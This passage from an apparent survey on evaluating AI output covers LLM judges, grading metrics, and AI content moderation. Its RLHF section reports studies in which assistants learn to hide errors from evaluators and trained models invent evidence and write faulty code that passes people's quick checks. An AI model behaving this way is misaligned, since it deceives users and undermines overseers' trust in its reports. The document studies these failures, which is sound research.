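The paper's abstract also says that GPT-4 "even surpasses human performance on high-certainty samples". These samples are the questions on which each judge was confident. GPT-4 got 38 out of 48 right and the crowdworkers got 30 out of 42, a difference of 8 percentage points with a standard error of about 9. The two sets of questions may also have differed in difficulty, and the crowdworkers did slightly better on the remaining questions. The result supports the weaker but still useful claim that GPT-4 can often identify when a description is informative. On the full set of survey questions, it was right 80% of the time when confident and 60% otherwise.

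A person's past choices may be more informative than a demographic description. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose answers as each user would. Their own model matched these choices 53% of the time with no information about the user, 64% with a profile that GPT-4 had inferred from two earlier choices, 76% with one inferred from 32, and 80% with the true profile. These simulated users are probably more consistent than real ones, since each follows a short written description.

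Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea on real people in *SynthesizeMe!*. Their benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, contains the choices of 854 users of Chatbot Arena and PRISM. A language model proposes reasons for a user's earlier choices and writes a description of the user, which a model judge then reads. This improved the judge's accuracy on the Arena data by 4.4%. Several image studies found gains of similar size when they gave a model information about the user.

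### Training a model on what looks good

A judge's mistakes have larger effects when developers use the judgments as a training reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT, a chatbot writes answers, a reward model scores them by predicting what labellers would approve of, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the labellers see only part of the situation, training rewards answers that look good based on that part.

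Length is a simple example. Dubois and colleagues trained a reward model on crowdworkers' choices and used it to select the best of 16 answers to each instruction. This roughly doubled the average length, from 278 to 570 characters. When they optimised harder against the reward model, the predicted reward kept rising, but people's approval rose and then fell. The team reproduced the fall with simulated labellers whose choices varied and were sometimes reversed at random, but not with a single, very consistent GPT-4 judge. This suggests that label noise contributes to the fall, along with missing context.

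In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model an evaluator who sees only some of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest and rewards the system according to that belief. Suppose an assistant installs software for a user who reads only the log. The installation works 70% of the time. Success is worth 1 to the user, a failure that appears in the log is worth 0, and a hidden failure is worth −0.5 because the user discovers it later, at a worse moment.

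| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value as the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves error messages in the log | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Hides error messages | 0.55 | 0.85 |

The second row assumes that the evaluator takes a clean log to mean a 90% chance of success, and so estimates the value as 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85. The true value is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = 0.55. Training on the evaluator's feedback therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors. The assistant can learn this without intending to deceive, because hiding errors earned more reward. An evaluator who knew that the assistant hid errors would expect success only 70% of the time and estimate 0.55, so the problem also depends on the evaluator not noticing.

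Missing information can also cause the opposite problem. Suppose a quiet, successful installation is worth 1 to the user, but a cautious evaluator who sees no details gives it 0.8. If the assistant adds a long log, the time the user wastes on it lowers the value to 0.9, but the evaluator can now see that everything worked and gives it 0.9. The assistant therefore learns to produce a log that the user would be better off without.

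Lang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, these are the only two ways to go wrong. Let J be the true average value of a way of behaving and J<sub>obs</sub> its average value in the evaluator's eyes. Then

J<sub>obs</sub> = J + E<sup>+</sup> − E<sup>−</sup>

where E<sup>+</sup> is the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the result and E<sup>−</sup> the average amount of underestimation. Suppose that training finds the behaviour with the highest J<sub>obs</sub>, and that this is not the best behaviour by J. Compared with the best behaviour, J is lower but J<sub>obs</sub> is at least as high. So either E<sup>+</sup> has risen, which the paper calls deceptive inflation, or E<sup>−</sup> has fallen, which it calls overjustification, or both.

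A developer who knew exactly what the evaluator could see might try to correct for the evaluator's limited view. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes recovers the true values. They also show that in other realistic cases several sets of values fit the feedback equally well, and the developer could not tell which is right by collecting more feedback of the same kind.

In the installation example, the evaluator can't see what the assistant did, whereas InstructGPT's labellers couldn't see what the customer wanted. The assistant doesn't know the customer's purpose either, so it can't conceal it, but training still favours answers that suit the purposes a stranger would assume. A labeller might rate a full list of toys above a question about the children's ages, even if the parent would gladly have answered the question.

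### People misled after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the danger on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used RLHF to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer or program was correct. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure approval and correctness separately.

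After the training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong work rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence for wrong answers, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried. The judges mainly lacked time, rather than private facts about an author, so an expert with more time might have caught many of the errors. But a labeller with a few minutes and hundreds of answers to judge is similarly short of time.

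### Feedback after the outcome

One remedy is to delay the judgment until more of the facts are available. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues argue that ordinary feedback depends on the evaluator's prediction of the outcome, which the chatbot's answer can distort. For example, a shopper may be pleased to hear that a television has every feature they want, but less pleased after buying it and finding that one is missing. The researchers therefore showed evaluators a simulated outcome before asking for feedback.

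They tested this on chatbots that advised people about purchases, restaurants and online courses. In both simulations and human evaluations, chatbots trained on the later feedback gave advice that served users better than chatbots trained on immediate feedback. Their theoretical analysis suggests that the method can help even if the chatbot itself simulates the outcome, because the evaluator then sees a possible consequence of the advice before judging it.

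The method depends on the simulated outcome including whatever matters to the user. A simulation can show that the television lacks a feature, but not that the buyer wanted it for a parent with poor eyesight, unless someone has provided that fact. Asking real buyers a month later would avoid this problem, but it would delay the results, and many of the buyers would be out of reach by then.

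## Grading essays, expert answers and research proposals

An exam question is a kind of prompt. Its author had a purpose in setting it, and someone has to judge the answers. The author knows what a good answer should contain and usually puts part of this into a rubric, a list of criteria for awarding marks. The student knows what they were trying to say. An outside grader, whether a hired teacher or a language model, has only the rubric and the answer, and must infer what else the author wanted and what the student meant.

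A student who meant the right thing but wrote something else normally loses the mark, because an exam measures what students can put on the page. The student's intent becomes important when an answer is ambiguous, or when the teacher wants to correct a misunderstanding. The question-setter's unwritten intent often matters more. If a history teacher wants an essay on the causes of a war but the rubric lists only "depth", an outside grader may give top marks to a detailed account of the battles.

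To find out whether a machine grades as the question-setter would, researchers would need to compare its marks with the setter's own. They usually use marks from other trained graders instead.

### Essay scores and weighted kappa

Two graders using a six-point scale often differ by a point, which is a much smaller problem than differing by four. Researchers therefore tend to report quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size:

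κ<sub>w</sub> = 1 − D<sub>observed</sub> / D<sub>chance</sub>

D<sub>observed</sub> is the average squared difference between the two graders' scores for the same essay. D<sub>chance</sub> is the average squared difference when each score from one grader is paired with every score from the other.

In the earlier example, one teacher gave four essays 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the other gave them 3, 4, 5 and 6. Their scores always differ by one point, so D<sub>observed</sub> is 1. D<sub>chance</sub> is 3.5, so the weighted kappa is 1 − 1/3.5, or 0.71. The correlation between their scores is 1, and their ordinary kappa is below zero because they never give the same essay the same score. Weighted kappa is a reasonable compromise between the two, but it can still seem acceptable when one grader is consistently stricter.

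The claim that machines grade essays as well as people do became widely known in 2012, when the Hewlett Foundation sponsored a competition for automated scoring systems. Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner reported that the machines' scores matched human scores about as closely as human graders' scores matched each other. Les Perelman, who had directed writing programmes at MIT, objected that the comparison favoured the machines. Human graders were compared with each other individually, while the machines were compared with a final score based on both graders' marks. He also pointed out that some tasks called for a paragraph rather than an essay, and argued that the machines' scores depended heavily on length.

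Similar claims about language models followed. In *Can LLMs Grade Short-Answer Reading Comprehension Questions* (2023), GPT-4 sorted pupils' answers into three classes and matched the reference labels more closely than expert raters did. The paper treats human agreement as effectively a ceiling on a model's accuracy, even though GPT-4 exceeded that ceiling.

### Scoring against an estimated true score

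A machine's weighted kappa depends on how careful the human graders were. PRMSE, short for "proportional reduction in mean squared error", is a measure designed to avoid this. It compares the machine with an essay's "true score", meaning the average mark it would get from a very large number of similar graders:

PRMSE = 1 − E[(M − T)²] / Var(T)

M is the machine's score, T is the true score, E is the average over essays, and Var(T) is the variance of T. A machine that always gives the true score gets 1, and one that gives every essay the average true score gets 0.

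Nobody observes T, but researchers can estimate both parts of the formula if two people have independently graded some of the essays. Half of the average squared difference between those two people's scores is an estimate of v, the variance of one grader's errors. Subtracting v from the average squared difference between machine and grader leaves the machine's error against the true score. Subtracting v from the variance of a grader's scores leaves the variance of the true scores. So

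PRMSE = 1 − (D<sub>machine–grader</sub> − v) / (Var(H) − v)

where H is a single human grader's score. This works if the graders' errors average out to zero and are unrelated to the machine's errors.

Suppose that the true scores of a set of essays have a variance of 1, and that a machine adds random errors with a variance of 0.25. A school tests it first against careful graders, whose errors have a variance of 0.1, and then against hurried graders, whose errors have a variance of 1. (The example ignores rounding to whole marks.)

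| Measure | Careful graders | Hurried graders |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa between two graders | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Weighted kappa between machine and grader | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| PRMSE of the machine | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| PRMSE of one grader | 0.90 | 0.00 |

By weighted kappa, the machine does worse than people in the first test and better in the second, although its scores are the same in both. A developer could get a "superhuman" result by hiring the hurried graders. PRMSE stays at 0.75 because the calculation removes the graders' own errors. With the careful graders, the machine's average squared difference from a grader is 0.35 and the variance of a grader's scores is 1.1. The formula subtracts the graders' error variance, 0.1, from both figures, which gives 1 − (0.35 − 0.1)/(1.1 − 0.1) = 0.75.

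The example also illustrates Perelman's objection. If the school compared the machine's scores with the average of two hurried graders' scores, the machine's weighted kappa would rise from 0.62 to 0.73, while the agreement between the two graders would stay at 0.50.

However, the "true" score T depends on the pool of graders. If they all reward long essays, T includes that bias, and a machine that counts words will get credit for matching it. If none of them knows that the teacher wanted causes rather than battles, T will also be wrong. PRMSE removes noise from the target label, but it can't correct for a bias or a lack of context that all the graders share.

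### Language models that grade expert work

By 2026, researchers were using language models to grade answers in subjects where qualified graders are expensive. Their results vary a lot, partly because the studies measure different things.

In *SteuerLLM* (2026), a study of language models for German tax law, three evaluators with a background in the subject graded 20 statements. All three gave the same grade to only three statements, and their reliability was 0.37, where 1 is perfect. Yet the automated grader ranked statements in much the same order as the evaluators' average grades, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.72 over 59 evaluations.

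These figures don't show that the machine was twice as reliable as a tax expert. The reliability figure falls when one evaluator is stricter than another, but a rank correlation doesn't. The machine was also scored against an average, which is less noisy than one person's grade. A fair comparison would use the same rank correlation to score each evaluator against the average of the other two.

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) gives a more comparable pair of figures for graders of AI-written answers to business cases. The automated score was within ten percentage points of a human's score 40% of the time, and two humans' scores were that close 46.7% of the time. The automated grader was also more lenient, by 6.4 points on average. This matters little when only ranking AI systems, but with a pass mark of 60, it would turn many scores in the high fifties into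 passes.

People who compared the automated score with a human one preferred the automated score or found the two equivalent in 74% of cases. The human scores may have contained mistakes, or several scores may have been defensible. The person who set the case might have been able to tell which, but the comparison used other graders.

#### Physicians and HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests language models on conversations about health. Physicians wrote the criteria for a good answer, and a model (GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's own version) checks whether each answer meets them. OpenAI also released 29,511 judgments for testing such graders. Two to five physicians labelled each one "met" or "not met".

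*MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on building medical language models, used this set to test another grader, Gemma-4-31B. The paper compared Gemma's labels with those of individual physicians and, for a human baseline, compared each physician's labels with those of the others who had judged the same answer. Gemma's F1, averaged over "met" and "not met", was 0.698, and the physicians' was 0.672.

Gemma and the physicians were both scored on how well they matched individual physicians, so Gemma did not have the easier target of matching pooled labels. Sampling error alone is also unlikely to explain its lead, given the large number of judgments. But Gemma could have led because it made fewer careless errors than the physicians or because it shared their common mistakes. The result supports using Gemma instead of an additional physician to check these criteria. It does not show that Gemma is better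 at recognising what a patient needed, because patients did not supply any of the labels.

A high average also doesn't guarantee that the resulting scores are interchangeable. When Gemma graded the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, the score it gave on the full HealthBench test was 6.9 points higher than the one OpenAI had published. The score was 11.6 points higher on the hardest conversations and 6.4 points lower on the consensus criteria. *MeditronFO* therefore compares models only when the same grader has scored them all, which seems wise.

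#### Professionals and GDPval

*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, relies more on the graders' own judgment. Experts in the relevant occupation saw a request and its reference files, then ranked two or more pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. OpenAI then trained an automated grader to make similar choices, and it agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

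A grader could exceed 71% agreement, so the 5-point gap is larger than it looks. If the experts' slips were spread evenly, as in the first example with the moderators, each expert gave the shared answer about 82% of the time and the automated grader gave it about 75% of the time.

The experts had a lot of relevant knowledge, but the human figure still measures agreement between outside graders. An accountant can judge whether a spreadsheet is sound without knowing whether the client wanted a quick estimate or a document for an auditor. If the request and files leave this out, two accountants may disagree because they imagine different clients, and a better automated grader could not settle which is right.

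More specific criteria can remove much of this uncertainty. *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, asks whether work passes or fails each criterion. Three human raters were unanimous on 99.7% of the criteria. They agreed with each other 99.8% of the time, and the automated grader agreed with them 96.2% of the time. *MKA* accurately describes this as matching 96.4% of human agreement, but the automated grader disagreed with a person about 19 times as often as another person did (3.8% against 0.2%).

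When people agree this closely, noise in their labels can't explain much of a model's shortfall, so its remaining disagreements with them are probably mistakes. The same was true of the X-rays on which every radiologist agreed. But written criteria don't always produce this much agreement. HealthBench's physicians often disagreed about whether an answer met the benchmark's criteria.

### Choosing between research proposals

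The qualities that make a research idea good are especially hard to write down. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models could predict which of two proposals an experienced AI safety researcher would prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right 60% of the time on 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Most of the 19 models scored within sampling error of guessing.

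In this comparison, unlike in the image contest, the people knew things that the models did not. The result could therefore make the models look worse at judging research than they are.

#### How the researchers made the labels

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals in response to 45 prompts that each described a research problem. Because no human wrote the proposals, there was no author's private purpose for a judge to miss, and the target was a reader's opinion. Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, spending about six minutes on it. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

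The team kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher reported strong confidence in their scores for both after the discussion and those scores differed by at least two points. That researcher's preference became the target label. The team also limited each proposal to ten appearances. A single researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so the test depends heavily on one person's taste.

#### What the 77% measures

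Baig and colleagues based the human baseline on the two researchers who had scored a proposal but had not discussed it with the person who supplied the label. This was simple when the two proposals being compared answered the same prompt. When the prompts differed, often no other researcher had scored both proposals. The team then drew one score for each proposal, possibly from different people, and checked whether the proposal with the higher score was also the one ranked higher in the label.

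Suppose Ana gives one proposal a 3 and Ben gives the other a 4. The method counts this as a preference for the proposal Ben scored, even if Ben is just a more generous scorer. The team therefore thinks the 77% agreement figure is slightly too low. Agreement was 83% on pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, but only 50 of the 92 pairs had such a researcher.

Other choices may have made the human figure too high. The team checked its conditions for keeping a pair by how much they increased agreement between these same researchers. Before the discussions and without filtering, agreement was only 53%. The human estimate also excludes seven pairs on which the other researchers' scores were tied, whereas the models had to answer all 92. Excluding them made little difference to the comparison, since Fable 5 was right on about 61% of the remaining 85.

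The results also depend on which pairs are included.

| Pairs of proposals | Human estimate | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All 92 | 77% | 60% |
| The 52 without the four most frequent proposals | About 70% | 62% |
| The 74 from different prompts | 76% | 69% with the prompts, 61% without |
| The 18 from the same prompt | 82% | 31% with the prompt, 47% without |

Without the four most frequent proposals, the gap shrinks from 17 points to about 8. Each score on 52 pairs has a standard error of more than 6 points, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

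#### What the researchers knew

Talking to a colleague about the proposals seems to have mattered a great deal. Among strongly confident judgments of proposals from the same prompt, agreement with the other pair of researchers was 59% before the discussions and 68% afterwards. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57%, but it should have helped too if discussion had only cancelled out random errors. The partners more probably told each other things that changed their minds, although each percentage comes from between 44 and 70 comparisons.

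Recordings of the discussions suggest why the researchers disagreed. Fable 5 sorted 129 disagreements by main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. A partner can correct either problem in a minute. Another 23% came from different predictions, for example about how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% came from weighing importance, feasibility and novelty differently.

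The models had no partner and no record of these conversations. In the main test, they received the two proposals, the rubric and a general description of the researchers, and predicted the score that one particular researcher had settled on after a discussion. They predicted these scores less well than the researchers in the human baseline, who had also each discussed the proposals with a colleague, though in different conversations.

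A researcher working alone is a better comparison for a model working alone. For proposals from different prompts, with strong confidence and a two-point difference in scores, researchers agreed with each other 59% of the time before discussion and 79% after. The 59% isn't directly comparable with Fable 5's score, because it measures agreement with another label from before discussion. But it makes it doubtful that a lone researcher would have scored near 77%. Baig and colleagues could test this by asking new researchers to predict the final labels from exactly what the models saw. They could also give the models notes from the discussions, with any mention of the final scores removed.

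Some context helped. Fable 5 scored 46% without the rubric, no better than guessing, and 60% with it. Adding examples of the researchers' earlier scores and comments raised the score of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, from 59% to 66%, higher than Fable 5's main result. But the same examples lowered Claude Opus 5's score from 51% to 41%. Models often used the examples to form crude rules about which techniques a particular researcher liked.

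#### Poor use of the available information

Missing context can't explain all of the models' errors. When two proposals answered the same prompt, models often chose the one that answered it more directly. Under the rubric, they were supposed to ignore this, because every proposal answered its prompt well enough. Hiding the prompt improved the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs by 17 points on average, which suggests that they had misjudged what the researchers cared about even though the rubric covered it.

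Baig and colleagues also asked the models which proposal in each pair was more novel. Claude Opus 4.8's answers correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.51, but hardly at all with its own choices of the better proposal. The other four models in this analysis showed a similar pattern. So the models could identify a quality that the researchers seemed to value, but it had little influence on their choices. A person who had spent years hearing colleagues dismiss unoriginal ideas might give novelty more weight.

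#### Scores near and below chance

Newer models did not do steadily better in the tests by Baig and colleagues. Claude Opus 5, the most recent of the 19 models tested (July 2026), scored 51%, and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 48% each. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest score, 41%.

A leading model is unlikely to be worse at judging research than random guessing. A score below chance can be bad luck, but it can also mean that the model has consistent preferences that differ from the labels. The test's design makes large swings in either direction more likely, because four proposals appear in ten pairs each and together make up 40 of the 92 pairs. A model that disagreed with the researchers about only those four could get all 40 pairs wrong. If it then guessed on the other 52, it would score about 28%. The low scores are good evidence that these models don't share this group's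 taste, but weaker evidence that they judge research badly.

Research judgment can also be measured without predicting anyone's opinion. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open problems in AI research and had them design experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. It scored models by how much computing power they needed to reach a given result. Twenty-four experts also took part, and Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

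This is compatible with the results on proposals, because choosing a problem is a different skill from investigating one that somebody else has chosen. But the target in *TasteVal* is an experimental result, so agreeing with the experts does not in itself affect a model's score. Proposals are harder to test this way, since someone would have to carry out both projects in each pair and then decide which had been more worthwhile.

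## Content moderation without the poster's context

A content moderator, like a grader, applies written rules to someone else's words. The poster may know things the moderator doesn't, such as who a joke was for or why a post repeats a slur. If the moderator guesses wrong, the platform may remove a harmless post or close an account the poster needs for work.

### Meta's figures

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would shift much of its moderation to more advanced AI systems over the next few years. Meta (2026) reported that in early tests these systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did and reduced the rate of mistakes by more than 60%. In July, a Meta spokesman gave broader figures, saying that the new tools made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and caught 10% more violations (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*).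 Meta repeated both numbers in November, describing them as averages from its latest tests.

None of these statements defines "mistake." Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts, of which 900 break the rules and 100 are harmless. Meta's percentages could then mean any of the following.

| Who removes the posts | Violating posts removed | Harmless posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 900 | 100 |
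| AI that removes 13% fewer harmless posts | 990 | 87 |
| AI whose share of wrongful removals is 13% lower | 990 | 94 |
| Solicitation AI that removes 60% fewer harmless posts | 1,800 | 40 |
| Solicitation AI whose share of wrongful removals is 60% lower | 1,800 | 75 |

If the "rate" Meta cited for solicitation meant the share of removals that were wrong, the number of people who wrongly lost a post fell by only about a quarter in this example, because the system removed many more posts. Meta may also count violating posts that stay up as mistakes, in which case its two claims overlap, because catching more violations automatically reduces mistakes.

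The published percentages also depend on who decides which removals were wrong. Meta does not say whether the percentages come from its comparison with its "most experienced reviewers" (design 3). If they do, a mistake is any decision that differs from a senior reviewer's, and removing a dry joke counts as correct when both the AI and the senior reviewer take it for an insult.

Meta's statements also leave out how many posts it tested, how it chose them, which languages they were in, who the human reviewers were and how often posters appealed successfully. The choice of posts could easily bias the result. If Meta looked for violations mainly among posts that the AI had flagged, it would find many that reviewers had missed and few that the AI had missed. Without the number of posts, readers can't tell whether a 13% difference is larger than sampling error.

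It is also unclear whether the AI and the human reviewers had the same information. One of Meta's examples is an account takeover that its AI prevented by noticing a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. Meta says that each change looks harmless on its own to a person reviewing the account. A reviewer who saw all three together might have been suspicious too. Some of the AI's lead may therefore come from combining records that reviewers did not see together, which is a good reason to use the AI but isn't evidence of better judgment.

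The figures give some support to the narrower claim that, on the posts Meta tested, its AI matched the company's reference decisions more often than its usual reviewers did. That is relevant to a company deciding whom to employ, but it doesn't show how often the AI or the reviewers understood the poster.

### The dispute over the figures

*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June 2026. Complaints followed. Constantin describes a couple who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers. Meta flagged their accounts for fraud and deception and denied their appeal a week later. More than 60,000 people signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. Meta replied that its older tools, not the new ones, had banned all five accounts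 the New York Times asked about.

One of the people who lost accounts had run a Juneteenth group for 17 years. Meta removed them over alleged child exploitation material, but hackers had taken over the accounts. A moderator who looked only at the material might well have judged it correctly and still punished the wrong person.

On 25 November 2026, the Guardian published the accounts of Meta employees who called the change "a mess". *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises their claims that the AI systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. The employees also said that users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected, and that some teams have only half or two-thirds of their former staff. Meta denied that its moderation was dysfunctional, repeated the 13% and 10% figures,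 and pointed out that people can appeal.

The employees know the systems from the inside, but they probably hear about failures more often than successes, and their account gives no error rates. Meta has error rates but has published only averages. Both could be right. Suppose that reviewers make mistakes on 10% of posts in every language. If the AI makes mistakes on 8% of posts in major languages, which are four-fifths of the total, and on 11.5% of the rest, its average is

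0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 11.5% = 8.7%

This is 13% better than the reviewers overall but 15% worse in the smaller languages. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages, so separate results for each language would be useful.

People may also judge a system by the kind of mistakes it makes. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) showed 225 participants the output of invented classifiers that sorted sentences about laptops and jackets. Three of the classifiers were right 73% of the time, but one made its mistakes on easy sentences, one on difficult sentences and one on sentences that nobody could classify. Participants thought the classifier was less accurate when its mistakes were on easier sentences. An AI moderator that makes fewer mistakes than people could still seem worse if it removes posts that any person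 would recognise as harmless.

### Scoring a classifier against each person's stable view

A reference decision also hides disagreement among the people who made it. *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, by Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), presents a method for measuring how many people would agree with a classifier once their careless mistakes are removed. Its main example is a set of 1.8 million online comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit, each labelled toxic or not by several raters.

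The method starts with raters who labelled the same comment more than once. Let p be the probability that a label differs from the one the rater would usually give, which is the rater's stable view. A rater who labels a comment twice contradicts themselves if exactly one of the two labels is a slip, so the rate of self-contradiction is

r = 2p(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

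The Jigsaw data contain 100,696 repeated labels. Raters contradict themselves more often on contested comments, so the team grouped comments by the share of raters who called them toxic and estimated p for each group. In the group that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a p of 17.6%.

The next step removes the slips. Suppose that six raters in ten call a comment toxic, and let s be the share whose stable view is "toxic". The observed 60% consists of people with that view who did not slip and people with the opposite view who did:

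0.6 = s(1 − p) + (1 − s)p

With p at 0.176, s is about 65%. Gordon and colleagues express about the same split as 54% toxic, 28% not toxic and 18% slips to discard. Removing noise moves the comment slightly further from an even split, but 35% of people still consistently disagree with the majority.

The team then drew ten labels for each comment from these corrected shares and tested classifiers against each label. On the example comment, no classifier can agree with more than 65% of people. The table shows results for an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority label and for a real one built on a popular design. ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so guessing gets 0.5.

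| Classifier | Scored against | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the majority label | The majority | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always gives the majority label | Each person's stable view | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Real model | The majority | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Real model | Each person's stable view | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The recall of 0.49 means that about half of all stable "toxic" judgments concern comments that most raters consider harmless. The same correction barely affected tasks with clearer answers. A classifier that always gave the majority label still scored 99.7% at identifying which meaning a word had in a sentence and 91.1% at classifying photographs of things like cats and cars.

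The size of the drop for toxicity depends on how well the method removes slips. Scoring against the raw labels, slips included, gives a ROC AUC of 0.70, so removing slips recovers only a small part of the 0.30 shortfall from a perfect score. A second way of estimating p, which predicts each rater's labels from those of similar raters, gives 0.81. In 2,662 cases, a rater had labelled the same comment at least three times, which gave a better estimate of that rater's stable view. On these cases, the correction closed only about a third of the gap between the ROC AUC from single labels and the one from the better estimates, so some of the disagreement that remains after the correction is probably still noise.

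More recent methods try to keep and use the stable disagreement. *Jury Learning* (2022) trains a model to predict individual raters' judgments, so a developer must openly choose whose views should settle a case. *NUTMEG* (2025) estimates a separate correct label for each group of raters while still removing mistakes.

All of these methods measure readers' views. A rater who consistently mistakes a certain kind of joke for an insult has a stable view, and the deconvolution treats that view as the correct label for that person. This is reasonable when a platform wants to know how many readers would support a removal. But the rater's consistency doesn't make up for missing context, and the methods don't count the poster's own view of the joke.

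### Showing raters the conversation

Some missing context is easy to supply because the platform already has it, most obviously the comment that a reply answers. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) compares two sets of human labels for 9,903 replies to comments on news sites. Raters who saw each reply alone called 7.2% of them toxic (about 710), while raters who also saw the comment above called 1.2% toxic (about 120). Different people produced the two sets, so context may not account for the whole drop.

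*Graphically Speaking* (2025) describes two earlier experiments with smaller effects and cites both as evidence that tests of abuse detection need context. When annotators relabelled 8,000 tweets with all the preceding messages in view, the share they called abusive fell from 18% to 10%. Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2020) found that seeing the title and previous comment changed only 5% of labels on 250 Wikipedia discussion comments, mostly from non-toxic to toxic. Context can change labels in either direction. An angry reply may turn out to be a fair answer to an insult, and "exactly, all of them" looks harmless to a reader who can't see what the writer was agreeing with.

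Language models did not benefit in the same way as the news-site raters. Yue tested seven models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on comments that raters had judged alone. Raters called 7.6% of the comments toxic, compared with 22% for Haiku and 27% for Sonnet. Much of the excess came from the word "you" and its forms. The table shows how often each judge flagged comments that most raters had called non-toxic.

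| Judge | Comments without "you" | Comments with four or more |
|---|---|---|
| One human rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |

Long comments contain more uses of "you" and may also be ruder, but the pattern held among comments of similar length. To test whether the word itself caused the pattern, Yue replaced it with "they" by a fixed rule and had the models judge both versions. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the version with "they". Among clearly harmless replies deep in a thread, the change lowered the share Haiku flagged from 28.4% to 19.5%.

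The models might have been flagging real hostility that the raters missed, but Haiku's flag rate also rose from 8.3% to 42.9% among comments that no rater had found at all toxic or insulting. It also over-flagged "you" on Wikipedia and Reddit when Yue asked about personal attacks or abuse in the same terms the human labellers there had used.

Replies deep in a thread address other people more often, so Haiku's mistakes create a false trend. Toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of replies according to the raters' labels, but rises by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. A researcher who relied on Haiku would wrongly conclude that arguments become more toxic as they get longer.

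Haiku's distortion among replies grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level when it was shown the comment above, even though that comment lets a reader see that "you" is just part of an answer. Sonnet's stayed about the same. Replacing "you" in both the reply and the comment above removed only a quarter of Haiku's distortion in exchanges where someone was addressed, so the models were reacting to more than the pronoun. Context only helps a judge who uses it well, and the human raters seem to have used it far better on this task than the models did.

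Agreement scores would not have revealed the problem. In one of Yue's comparisons, Haiku had a higher kappa with the raters than Google's Gemma 3 (0.31 against 0.26), but toxicity rose with depth in Haiku's ratings and fell in both Gemma's and the raters'. Yue proves that even with a kappa of 0.9, a model's ratings could show anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65, because kappa doesn't depend on where in a conversation the mistakes are. A platform with a good average score could likewise have mistakes concentrated among people who argue back.

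### Reclaimed slurs and remarks about a group

The comment above a reply doesn't show who the poster is. Some members of groups targeted by a slur use the word among themselves as a joke or with pride. An outsider who reads the same sentence without knowing who wrote it may call it abuse.

*ModelCitizens* comes close to testing this. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) took 2,520 short posts about eight groups, including Black people, Muslims, women and LGBTQ+ people. For each post, three members of the group and three outsiders rated how toxic it would be to that group. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote a comment before and after each post to imitate a Reddit conversation. After the team removed the poor ones, this added 4,302 items.

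Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Some of that is probably noise. In the earlier example, where two moderators agree 68% of the time, two panels of three moderators from the same group would reach different majority verdicts on about 19% of posts. But outsiders called posts toxic more often than members did, and noise alone wouldn't make the disagreement lean in one direction. Outsiders were especially likely to see harm where members did not in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. In posts about Asian people, they more often missed harm that members saw.

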